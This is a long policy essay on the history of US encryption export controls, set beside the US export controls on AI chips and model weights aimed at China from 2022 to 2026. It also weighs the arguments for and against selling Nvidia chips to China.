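Bernstein won again in the lower court, and in May 1999 an appeals panel ruled for him by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) wrote for the majority in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. She concluded that requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint on speech, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion without court review. The government argued that source code was different because it could control a computer. Fletcher rejected this argument, saying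 that computers would soon respond to spoken commands too, and that this should not give the government power to license speech. The court later withdrew the opinion (IT Law Wiki, *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*), so it never became a binding precedent.

### Foreign products and lost sales

Software companies argued that the controls did not keep strong encryption from foreigners, who could buy it from someone else. To support this argument, the security company Trusted Information Systems began counting encryption products around the world in 1993. By December 1997 it had found 656 foreign products from 29 countries. Hoffman and colleagues updated the survey in 1999 and found 805 from 35 countries, including 139 from Britain and 104 from Germany. At least 167 of these products used algorithms stronger than DES.

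These counts have weaknesses. An industry group helped pay for the 1999 survey, and a count of products doesn't measure how many people used them. As of 1996, Trusted Information Systems had obtained copies of fewer than a tenth of the products whose brochures it had collected. The National Research Council read some of the product literature and found serious flaws. One British product, for example, accepted keys of a single character. American products were not necessarily better. A reviewer with no training in cryptography got into files protected by four of eight popular American programs in less than two hours.

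The German company Brokat is more persuasive evidence than the totals. It entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half the European market. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so American firms were losing sales of whole banking systems because their products lacked one feature.

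Nobody could say how much the controls cost overall. The National Research Council's estimates of the affected market ranged from several hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions. Its committee still recommended relaxing the controls gradually rather than abolishing them, and readily allowing exports of DES, which uses a 56-bit key. The administration relaxed controls on 56-bit products in 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, but that same year DES proved breakable in under three days.

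### Why the government gave way

The White House announced a new policy in September 1999, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put it into effect the following January. The bureau, which later became BIS, let companies sell encryption with keys of any length to individuals and businesses in almost every country, usually after a technical review. Companies could also sell widely available "retail" products to foreign governments, but other sales to governments still needed a licence. Anyone could post free source code online after notifying the bureau by email. Foreign employees of American computer companies could work on encryption in the United States without a licence, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000). Exports remained banned to seven countries that the United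 States accused of supporting terrorism, including Iran and North Korea.

The courts probably influenced how the government treated free source code. But the Bernstein ruling protected only source code, and most companies sold software in machine-readable form. Another federal court had rejected a similar challenge in 1996. The litigation therefore explains little about why Netscape and Microsoft could now export browsers with 128-bit keys.

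Civil-liberties groups helped defeat Clipper and joined the industry in supporting a bill to end most of the controls. By 1999 more than half the House of Representatives had co-sponsored it. This pressured the administration to act, although many members may have been thinking of software jobs rather than privacy.

Competition had the clearest influence on the terms of the new policy. In the January rule, the bureau promised that American exporters would not be at a disadvantage if the European Union freed its encryption exports. The EU did so in June 2000 for exports to a list of friendly countries. That October, a second rule, also titled *Revisions to Encryption Items*, removed the waiting period and the special treatment of government buyers for EU members and eight other countries, all on the EU's list.

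George Washington University, where Hoffman worked, suggests that its survey arguably led to the change (project page, CSPRI's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*). The timing fits, since the White House acted three months after the survey came out. But the earlier survey had already found 656 foreign products, and the government had kept most of its controls. In the meantime, the internet had grown, and with it the number of businesses that would refuse to buy software without strong encryption.

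The market-share argument therefore prevailed in a dispute where US firms competed mostly with firms in friendly countries. Intelligence officials still got part of what they wanted, because the government continued to review products before sale and to require licences for many sales to foreign governments.

### What the controls delayed, and what they left behind

The government expected export controls only to delay the spread of encryption. Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that their ability to read foreign communications would inevitably decline, and they wanted to slow the decline. The council's committee agreed that the controls had slowed it somewhat. American companies made more than half of the world's sales of information technology, and very few foreign firms built encryption into general-purpose software, so keeping encryption weak in American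 products kept it weak in much of the world.

The delay caused by the controls is harder to estimate. Few people used encryption in the United States either, so lack of interest must explain part of its slow spread abroad. The major powers designed their own ciphers, which the controls could not affect. Any intelligence benefit probably came from monitoring smaller governments, companies and criminals that relied on commercial products. The value of what the NSA read as a result is not public.

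The damage to security lasted much longer than the policy. When a browser connects to a server, the two programs select a kind of encryption that both support. In the 1990s, programmers included a weak "export" mode so that American software could communicate with exported versions. Many servers still had this mode in 2015, when researchers announced two attacks that exploited it.

The first, called FREAK, became public in March. An attacker who could intercept a connection altered the browser's request so that the server offered a 512-bit export key. Bugs in several popular browsers made them accept it. Breaking such a key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing power. University of Michigan researchers scanned the internet and found that 36.7 percent of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted the export mode. So did 9.6 percent of the million most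 popular sites. The NSA's public website was also vulnerable.

Logjam, announced that May, exploited export-grade keys in a different method of key exchange. It affected 8.4 percent of the million most popular sites. Many servers used the same 512-bit number, so after a week of calculation on that number, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. These percentages count vulnerable servers, whether or not anyone attacked them. But the export limit was still making Americans less secure fifteen years after the government dropped it.

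### How model weights compare with encryption

Model weights share the features that made encryption software hard to control. Anyone with a copy can make perfect duplicates for almost nothing and send them across a border without customs noticing. Once someone publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. As with encryption, the availability of comparable products abroad can also undermine a control on weights.

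It is much harder to make a substitute for a controlled AI model than for controlled encryption software. Strong encryption algorithms were public knowledge, and one skilled programmer could turn them into a working product. Training a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Biden administration's rule on weights, takes a large data centre and a great deal of money. Far fewer organisations can do that than could write an encryption program in 1999, so a control on weights has fewer suppliers to cover. Weights also take up much more space. PGP fitted on a floppy disk, while a model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes. That still fits on a portable drive, but PGP could run on an ordinary personal computer, while a model that size needs many advanced chips, which governments can control separately.

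Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, doubt that this difference helps much. They argue that an adversary can reproduce a model's behaviour without seeing its weights, by training another model on its outputs (a technique often called distillation), and conclude that keeping weights secret is futile for preventing proliferation. That goes too far, because a copied encryption program is identical to the original, whereas an imitation of a model may be less capable and costs money to train. But they are right that a control on weights alone does not prevent distillation.

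Key length also gave officials a convenient measure of encryption's strength. They could allow 40-bit keys and refuse 56-bit keys, knowing how much harder the longer ones were to break. The amount of computing used to train an AI model is a much rougher guide to what the model can do, and Khlaaf and colleagues point out that developers have matched the performance of large models with far less computing.

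The legal argument from Bernstein would be harder to make for AI model weights. Judge Fletcher's reasoning depended on people writing and reading source code to exchange ideas. Hardly anyone can read a list of two trillion numbers, so weights are closer to the machine-readable code that her opinion did not cover. People defending the publication of weights could still use her point that speech does not lose its protection merely because a computer can act on it.

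## How did rivalry with China produce the chip controls of 2022 to 2025?

On 7 October 2022 the United States cut off most sales to China of its best AI chips and the machines used to make them. Officials justified the rule by pointing to Chinese weapons and surveillance. Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had stated a broader aim of keeping as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. The military concern was older than the talk of an AI race and would probably have produced some controls by itself, but the wish for a lead better explains how far the controls went.

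### From China's 2017 plan to Sullivan's speech

In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race began with this plan. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the moment to the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting uses such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. The next year Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military. At this stage people mostly used the plan to argue for military spending and light regulation.

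Export controls became more prominent in the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, led. The Commission warned that the United States was not prepared for Chinese competition. It wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI, and it wanted tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. For chips, it set the fairly modest goal of staying at least two generations ahead of China. At a summit the Commission held that July, Sullivan said that long-term American leadership in technology "is not assured" (White House transcript, 2021).

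Sullivan dropped the two-generation goal in a September 2022 speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the Commission's work. Days earlier, the group had warned that the United States could lose its technology competition with China. In the speech, published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), Sullivan described the old policy as a "sliding scale" that kept the country only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

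He also drew a lesson from that year's sanctions on Russia, which he said had forced the country to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. In his view, export controls could be a "new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries, as well as a way to prevent harm. Two weeks later, at a Brookings event, the White House official Tarun Chhabra cited the speech as the administration's overall approach to technology competition (Brookings, 2022).

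In the speech, Sullivan was explaining a policy that officials had already begun to carry out. In late August, the government had told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China its two best AI chips, the A100 and the H100.

### Why a larger lead needs a different kind of control

If each generation of chips is twice as fast as the one before, a sliding scale of two generations always lets a rival buy a chip a quarter as fast as the best. The limit rises as chips improve, much as the American limits on computers rose in the 1990s. If officials freeze the limit instead, the gap widens even without a tighter rule. After three more generations, the rival's best imported chip will be only one thirty-second as fast as the leader's.

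Freezing the limit on chip exports keeps the gap growing only if the rival cannot make better chips itself. A frozen limit gives a buyer a strong reason to build its own factories, which it would have less reason to do if it could always import fairly recent chips. A government that wants the gap to keep growing therefore has to restrict chipmaking machines as well as chips. It also has to worry about civilian buyers, because a chip in a Chinese internet company's data centre reduces the American lead in AI even if the military never uses it.

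The new aim, to keep the lead as large as possible, also sets no limit on the controls. Almost any useful chip reduces the lead a little, so officials can always find a reason to refuse a sale. When the aim was to stay two generations ahead, they could approve the sale of an older chip and show that the lead was intact.

### The rule of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave three main grounds for the new rule. Officials said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones, and to make military decisions faster and more accurate. They also said it was using AI to monitor its citizens without regard for human rights. As background to these uses, they mentioned China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

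The rule required a licence to export to China any chip that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Officials would refuse most applications by default. The requirement also covered many chips made abroad with American technology, which mattered because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. Separate provisions restricted parts for Chinese supercomputers and foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, the government's list of foreign parties that need special licences.

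For chipmaking, the rule controlled certain machines outright and also restricted what suppliers could send to advanced factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the kinds of factory it covered:

- those making logic chips, which do calculations, with modern three-dimensional transistors at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or below (smaller numbers mean newer generations)
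- those making DRAM, the working memory in computers, at 18 nanometres or less
- those making NAND flash, which stores data permanently, with 128 or more layers

Officials would apply a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned factories and consider multinational companies' factories in China case by case. The rule also required Americans to get a licence before helping such a factory, even if the equipment was entirely foreign. An engineer from California, for example, now needed a licence to service a Japanese machine at a plant in Wuhan.

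The equipment controls took effect the same day, without a prior public comment period. The Bureau of Industry and Security later defended this speed in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), arguing that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile machines and supercomputer parts.

The new licence requirement for chips did not extend to deemed exports inside the United States. Sullivan's speech had called for attracting the world's best scientists and engineers as well as keeping the largest possible lead, and a deemed-export rule would have made it harder for American chip companies to employ Chinese scientists and engineers.

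### Bringing in the Netherlands and Japan

The United States consulted its allies but imposed the October controls alone, and it could not keep them effective for long without allied help. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron and Nikon make other essential equipment. If these companies had kept selling freely to China, American toolmakers would have lost customers while Chinese factories kept running on Dutch and Japanese machines.

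The Commission had recommended in 2021 that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands jointly deny China advanced lithography machines. Under American pressure, the Dutch had already withheld a licence for ASML's most advanced type since 2019. In January 2023 the three governments reached an unpublished agreement in Washington. Japan announced controls on 23 types of equipment in March and put them into effect in July. The Dutch controls took effect in September and extended the restrictions to the better machines of ASML's previous type.

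Neither Japan nor the Netherlands presented its controls as part of a race with China or named China as the target. Japan's industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said the measures were not aimed at any particular country. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament she wanted to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable military uses, avoid strategic dependence and preserve Dutch technological leadership.

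The race framing probably did little to persuade these allies, and it may have put them off. They could defend joining the controls at home by citing shared worries about military use. Appeals to American leadership gave ASML and the Dutch government reason to suspect that they were giving up sales to benefit American companies. Both countries may also have avoided the language of rivalry to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation, so their silence is weak evidence about what persuaded them.

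The United States also had leverage because foreign machines often contain American parts, which gives it a legal basis for controlling them. In October 2023 it claimed authority over two older ASML models that the Dutch rules did not cover. The Dutch government began licensing those models itself in September 2024, so that ASML would apply to The Hague rather than to Washington.

### Three Nvidia chips and two sets of thresholds

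The 2022 rule calculated a chip's processing score by multiplying the trillions of operations it could perform each second by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. The chip could also exchange data with other chips at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions and Nvidia needed a licence to sell it to China.

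Nvidia had disclosed in August that the restrictions might affect about $400 million in expected quarterly sales, as Fortune (2023) reported. It soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The rule covered only chips that met both its processing and data-transfer conditions, so the lower transfer rate kept the A800 outside it. An Nvidia spokesperson said that the new chip "meets the U.S. Government's clear test for reduced export control", in a Reuters report carried by Euronews (2022). Nvidia later sold China a similarly modified version of the H100, called the H800.

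The limit on data exchange was meant to slow the training of large models. Developers train these models on thousands of chips that must keep sharing results, so slower links leave the chips idle. But engineers can arrange the work so that the chips share less. After a year, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that some uncontrolled chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

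The October 2023 revision dropped the data-exchange condition. A processing score of 4,800 or more, now called total processing performance (TPP), was alone enough to bring a chip under the controls. The new rule covered the A800 and H800. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* notes that it also covered chips from Nvidia's competitors, including Intel's Gaudi 2 and AMD's MI250X.

A buyer could still have combined weaker chips, since three chips with a TPP of 1,600 add up to 4,800. CSET explains that officials could not simply lower the limit to 1,600, because that would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips. They therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Newer manufacturing methods fit more computing power into the same area, so density roughly indicates how advanced a chip is.

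For data-centre chips going to China, the 2023 rule had three outcomes:

- Full licence, usually refused: a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- Notice to the government 25 days before shipping, so that it could object: a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.
- No new requirement: everything else.

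Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, according to Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*. Its TPP was just under the 2,400 limit and its density was too low to trigger the other test, so Nvidia did not even have to give notice.

| Chip | Processing score (TPP) | Data exchange (gigabytes per second) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
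|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence (TPP too low) | No licence |

Because the government no longer limited data exchange, Nvidia could give the H20 faster links than the A100's. Nvidia also gave the H20 very fast memory, which is especially useful for inference (running a model after training it). SemiAnalysis estimated that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference with language models.

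Inference turned out to matter more than officials had expected when they wrote the controls. At the time, it was a small part of developing advanced models, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. Later models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 could use large amounts of computing power while working out an answer, and developers also began using inference to produce training data. Like the computer limits of the 1990s, the new thresholds did not fully measure how useful the hardware was. The H20 remained the best American AI chip China could buy until President Trump approved sales of the H200, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

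The 2023 revision also required exporters to get a licence to send the most powerful chips to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, or to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world. The aim was still to deny chips to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. In an example from CSET, officials would probably refuse a licence to sell an H100 to Alibaba's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia but approve one for a French cloud company there. Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in data centres owned by others.

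### The people who expected very powerful AI soon

Some of the people who shaped these policies thought AI might soon become far more powerful. Transformer, drawing on WIRED, names Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Jason Matheny among those behind the controls. All three had worked at CSET, and Chhabra and Buchanan later advised the White House on technology. But Transformer dates the growing concern about artificial general intelligence among senior officials to the period after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the first chip rule was already in force. Expectations of very powerful AI may have led a few officials to focus on chips early, but they explain the later rules better than the first one.

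The best-known public arguments came later still. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, considers the essay the clearest case for a "strategy of control", Carnegie's term for keeping the most advanced AI within a small group of American allies. Aschenbrenner argued that AI might greatly accelerate science within a few years and help to design biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Control of AI would then largely determine the balance of power. The location of data centres would also matter a great deal, because a government that hosts one could steal the model weights, or seize the building when a breakthrough looked close. He therefore opposed building data centres in Gulf monarchies, even friendly ones.

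Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a related argument that October in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente" of democracies that would develop AI quickly while limiting their rivals' access to chips. The group would use its advantage to gain military superiority and would offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. Unlike Aschenbrenner, who wanted above all to protect the lead, Amodei also wanted to use it to win other countries over to the democratic side.

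Like other arguments for strategic denial, both arguments depend on a decisive breakthrough coming soon, before the excluded countries can develop substitutes or find other suppliers. Neither man was neutral, since Amodei's company competes with Chinese laboratories and Aschenbrenner, shortly after publishing his essay, started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Their forecasts could still be right, but they came too late to have caused the rules of 2022 and 2023.

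Supporters of export controls also had a safety argument. The Carnegie Endowment describes a worry that a race between two countries already tempts both to cut corners, and that exporting large computing clusters could add a third or fourth competitor, making it harder for each to slow down for testing. This nonproliferation argument applies to India or Saudi Arabia as well as to China.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

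These ideas are clearest in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule extended licensing worldwide and divided countries into three groups.

The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained almost completely cut off. Most of the world, including India, Saudi Arabia, Israel, Switzerland and Poland, faced limits on how many chips it could buy.

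Each country in the middle group could import chips with a combined TPP of up to about 790 million from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the cap allowed roughly 50,000 of them. A government could double its cap by agreeing to American security standards. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer did not count towards the cap. Large American cloud companies could build data centres outside the caps if they met security requirements. However, they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country.

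The rule also introduced the first American control on model weights, because limits on chips can stop a country from training an advanced model but not from receiving a finished one. It required licences for the weights of the most capable closed models, with exceptions for companies based in the allied countries. The 2022 rule covered chips, equipment and related software and technology, not weights, although Transformer lists weights among that rule's targets.

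The rule combined control with what the Carnegie Endowment calls a "strategy of leverage", in which the United States uses access to its technology to win concessions. A country that wanted more chips had to improve its security and, in practice, align more closely with the United States. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

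Fear of Chinese weapons does not easily explain why the United States limited the number of chips in Poland. Concern about smuggling partly explains the limit, since a cap reduces the number of chips that anyone could divert to China. But officials could have inspected buyers instead, and smuggling has little to do with the requirement that American cloud companies keep half their computing power in the United States. That requirement makes more sense if officials wanted most of the world's advanced AI to remain in the United States and allied countries, either to win a race or to limit the number of countries that could build dangerous systems.

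### Would the controls have come without the race?

Officials justified the controls on grounds of both military security and technological leadership. In the press release announcing the 2022 rule, Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, said his "north star" was to keep sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services. His colleague Thea Kendler mentioned China's AI ambitions and American technological leadership, and Sullivan had already spoken openly of maximising the lead. These reasons are compatible in law, because the Export Control Reform Act treats leadership in science and technology as a requirement of national security. The bureau cited that principle when it revised the rule in 2023.

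Arguably, the controls would have come anyway, because the United States was already worried about Chinese supercomputers before China published its AI plan in 2017. In February 2015, it put four Chinese organisations on the Entity List because it believed their supercomputers supported nuclear weapons work. One of them, the National University of Defense Technology, had built two supercomputers with American chips. The government listed five more organisations over military supercomputing in June 2019 and another seven in April 2021. Officials under three presidents justified these decisions by what particular users were doing. American intelligence agencies also expected China to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

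Listing organisations one by one had limits, because others could buy on their behalf and much of the hardware came from foreign factories. In the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security added that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it harder to tell which products were for restricted uses. Kot similarly argues that Washington moves to country-wide controls when it can no longer tell civilian buyers from military ones. On this view, officials who had never thought about an AI race would still have imposed broad controls on China.

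Commercial lobbying doesn't explain the 2022 rule well, since the government restricted Nvidia's best products despite the sales at stake. It is harder to choose between Kot's explanation and the race narrative, because both predict a ban covering the whole country. But only Kot's explanation, that the main problem was telling buyers apart, predicts that a Chinese company would have had a better chance of getting a licence if it let inspectors in and proved its civilian purpose.

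The government did use inspections in this way for other exports. On the day it announced the chip controls, it also warned that it would put companies on the Entity List if China kept blocking checks on them. But the chip rule offered no such incentive. A Chinese hospital or online retailer faced a presumption of denial no matter how well it documented its plans, while a multinational's factory in China could get case-by-case review for chipmaking equipment. Officials may have thought that no inspection could reveal what someone was computing on a chip, as inspectors of supercomputers had found in the 1990s. Kot's explanation could then still hold, but Sullivan had given a simpler one, that the United States wanted China as far behind as possible.

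The thresholds also fit the race narrative better than a focus on weapons programmes. Officials set them to cover chips useful for training the most advanced AI models, and revised them in 2023 when Nvidia's substitutes proved nearly as good for that purpose. Designing a missile or modelling a nuclear explosion does not necessarily require the newest AI chips. Officials worried only about known weapons programmes could have concentrated on supercomputers, specialised equipment and military buyers, and would have had less reason to stop a Chinese internet company from training a better chatbot.

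## How did the same rivalry become a reason to sell chips to China?

The Trump administration barred Nvidia's H20 chip from China in April 2025, allowed it again in July, approved the much more powerful H200 in December and tightened the rules in November 2026. Officials agreed throughout that the United States had to win an AI race with China, but disagreed about whether it would help if Chinese companies ran on American chips. Lobbying, trade talks and a scandal seem to have decided the outcome more often than new evidence about China did.

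### From the H20 ban to the H200

The April ban covered a chip that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the 2023 thresholds. In May, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This loosened controls but was compatible with the tighter ones imposed in April, because a government can withhold chips from its rival while selling them to everyone else so that other countries do not come to rely on the rival's products.

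In July the administration extended its chip-sales policy to China itself. No major technology company had proposed giving China the best American hardware when the administration asked for comments on its AI strategy in March, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then lobbied Trump in person, arguing that the United States was better off if China depended on American chips than if it had none. Trump withdrew the ban on H20 sales, and the government was to receive 15 percent of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Lutnick told CNBC he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep" in a letter to Lutnick.

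Later that month the White House published its AI Action Plan, which had "Winning the Race" on the cover and opened by declaring a race for global dominance. The plan proposed exporting American chips, data storage and models to countries willing to join an American AI alliance, and stopping adversaries from using American innovations for their own ends. Those aims fit the policy of May 2025 better than the policy of July, when the government was again letting Nvidia sell to China.

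In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. That same morning, as the Atlantic Council think tank pointed out, federal prosecutors in Houston had announced that authorities had disrupted an operation to smuggle H200s and older H100s into China.

The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and a newer generation called Rubin was on its way. Trump had suggested selling Blackwells to China before he met President Xi Jinping in October, but he did not approve those sales. In effect, he returned to the sliding scale that Jake Sullivan rejected in 2022, under which China could buy chips a generation or two behind the best.

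Neither version of the race narrative easily justifies the revenue share. If a chip gives China a dangerous capability, paying the US Treasury does not make the chip less dangerous. If the aim is to win customers from Chinese suppliers, taking a quarter of the revenue works against it by giving Nvidia a reason to charge more. The revenue share did give the government a financial interest in the sales.

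Congress came close to limiting such sales that winter. The Gain AI Act would have given American companies the first chance to buy AI chips that Nvidia wanted to sell to China. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the act with White House support, and Congress dropped it from the annual defence bill. The January 2026 licensing rule revived part of the idea by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders.

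### Beijing limits its own purchases

Lutnick's remark about addiction angered Chinese officials, for whom the word recalls the opium trade that Western powers forced on China in the nineteenth century. They told developers to use domestic chips or older hardware instead of buying H20s. A few weeks later, China's internet regulator imposed a ban. Phenomenal World describes it as covering all Nvidia chips, while the Atlantic Council mentions only the H20 and gives security as the official reason.

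China banned imports of some Nvidia chips in May 2026, Semafor reported. Huang had just joined Trump's delegation to Beijing at the last minute. By November, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s. It was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, even though less advanced chips had earned it $2.4 billion in the region in the three months to October.

Beijing may have been protecting Chinese chipmakers or holding out for better American chips. The Atlantic Council thought either was possible in December 2025, and the H200 offer suggested that holding out could work. The import ban came after that offer, so protection explains it better, though Beijing could still have been hoping for Blackwell chips.

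### The argument for selling, premise by premise

David Sacks and Nvidia argued for selling chips to China on the grounds that China will build its own if it cannot buy American ones, that buying American chips will make it dependent on them for a long time, and that this dependence will give the United States leverage.

The claim about substitutes is mainly about Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips. The argument is that if Nvidia cannot sell in China, its former customers will buy from Huawei, which can use the money to expand production and improve its designs. There is some evidence for this. After Nvidia stopped shipping H200s, the industry analyst Ma Jihua told the state-run Global Times that a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips. Another analyst, Chen Jing, said that processors from Huawei and its competitor Cambricon could already handle many inference tasks.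 A state outlet has a reason to make American controls look futile, but most buyers who lose a supplier look for another.

However, China was already building its own chips when it could buy American ones. GZERO Media, a foreign-affairs outlet, cites smuggling as evidence that Chinese firms depend on American chips, but argues that the country is investing heavily in replacements anyway. Beijing's purchase bans are stronger evidence, because if the Chinese government reserves customers for Huawei whatever Washington does, American permission to sell cannot win those customers back.

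Some Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips enough to buy smuggled ones, but their government wants them to buy Chinese ones. Selling Nvidia's chips to China would slow Huawei most if the companies could choose freely, but since 2025 Beijing has repeatedly restricted their choice. Huang told House members in December 2026 that excluding Nvidia gives Huawei a protected home market. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against tighter controls. But Beijing was protecting that market even when Washington allowed sales.

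Chip sales could plausibly create lasting dependence because engineers learn one company's programming tools and write software that runs best on its chips. Switching then means rewriting the software and retraining the staff, even if another chip is just as fast. Marietje Schaake, cited in Phenomenal World, warns that AI becomes so embedded in critical systems that replacing it is expensive, while rapid progress makes it hard for other suppliers to keep up.

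This argument is most persuasive for countries without a chip industry. In China, programmers have already done some of the work of switching. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its V4-Pro model, and an open-source project lists support for running it on several Huawei systems. It is easier to switch hardware for running a finished model than for training one, so Chinese laboratories may depend on Nvidia longer for training. The Atlantic Council expects that Chinese companies will use American chips until domestic ones catch up, and will then almost certainly move away from Nvidia. In that case, the sales would help China through its chip shortage, and the dependence would end just as Chinese suppliers became competitive.

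Leverage is even harder to obtain. It requires a believable threat to stop selling, which gives the buyer a good reason to find another supplier. The American reversals of 2025 already gave Chinese companies that reason. China has leverage of its own because it dominates the supply of critical minerals that American industry needs. In October 2025, it announced sweeping controls on rare earth exports.

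South Korea gave way in the 1970s when the United States and Canada threatened to withhold reactors, but unlike China, it also relied on American troops for its defence. It is also unclear what the United States got from Beijing by allowing chip sales in 2025. Some China hawks assumed that Trump had withdrawn the H20 ban to win concessions in the coming trade talks, but the known price was a share of Nvidia's revenue.

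Supporters of selling also say that the revenue pays for research that keeps American companies ahead. This argument would be strongest if Nvidia had chips to spare. The Atlantic Council doubted that Nvidia could serve China without making American customers wait, and reported that university researchers were already struggling to get chips. If supply is limited, a sale to China partly replaces a sale to someone else, so it adds less to the research budget than its price suggests.

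### The argument that computing power is the American advantage

The case against selling starts from what each country already has. According to the Atlantic Council, Chinese laboratories build models that rival the best American ones, and China has plenty of talent and data. In 2024 it generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States. The clear American advantage is in total AI computing power, of which the United States had 74 percent of the world's supply in mid-2025 and China had 14 percent.

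On this view, selling H200s gives China the main thing it lacks. Chinese companies could link many of them into clusters that rival the performance of Blackwells, though at a higher price. They already do this with weaker domestic chips. Limiting sales to approved companies might not keep the chips from the military, because China has a policy of merging civilian and military industry.

The Atlantic Council also objects that Chinese companies with H200s could rent computing power to customers abroad, in competition with American cloud providers. Nvidia would gain a chip sale, but Amazon or Microsoft might lose a customer for years. So even an official who cares only about spreading American technology has to decide whether chips or cloud services matter more.

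Phenomenal World replies that DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 showed that the controls had failed to stop Chinese progress, because DeepSeek had either succeeded without American chips or obtained them despite the controls. But a control can slow a rival or raise its costs without stopping it. One successful model also does not show how many more DeepSeek could have trained, or how many users it could have served, with more computing power.

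Even commentators in China's state media think limited access to chips could hurt China. The Global Times cited a CNBC report that reduced access to Nvidia chips and limits on distillation could together widen the gap between the best American and Chinese models through 2027. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, told the paper that the gap "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are so expensive. He also thought China could match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap and widely available. Both predictions could come true, in which case a shortage of chips would make China lose the race to train the most powerful model, but perhaps not the race for customers.

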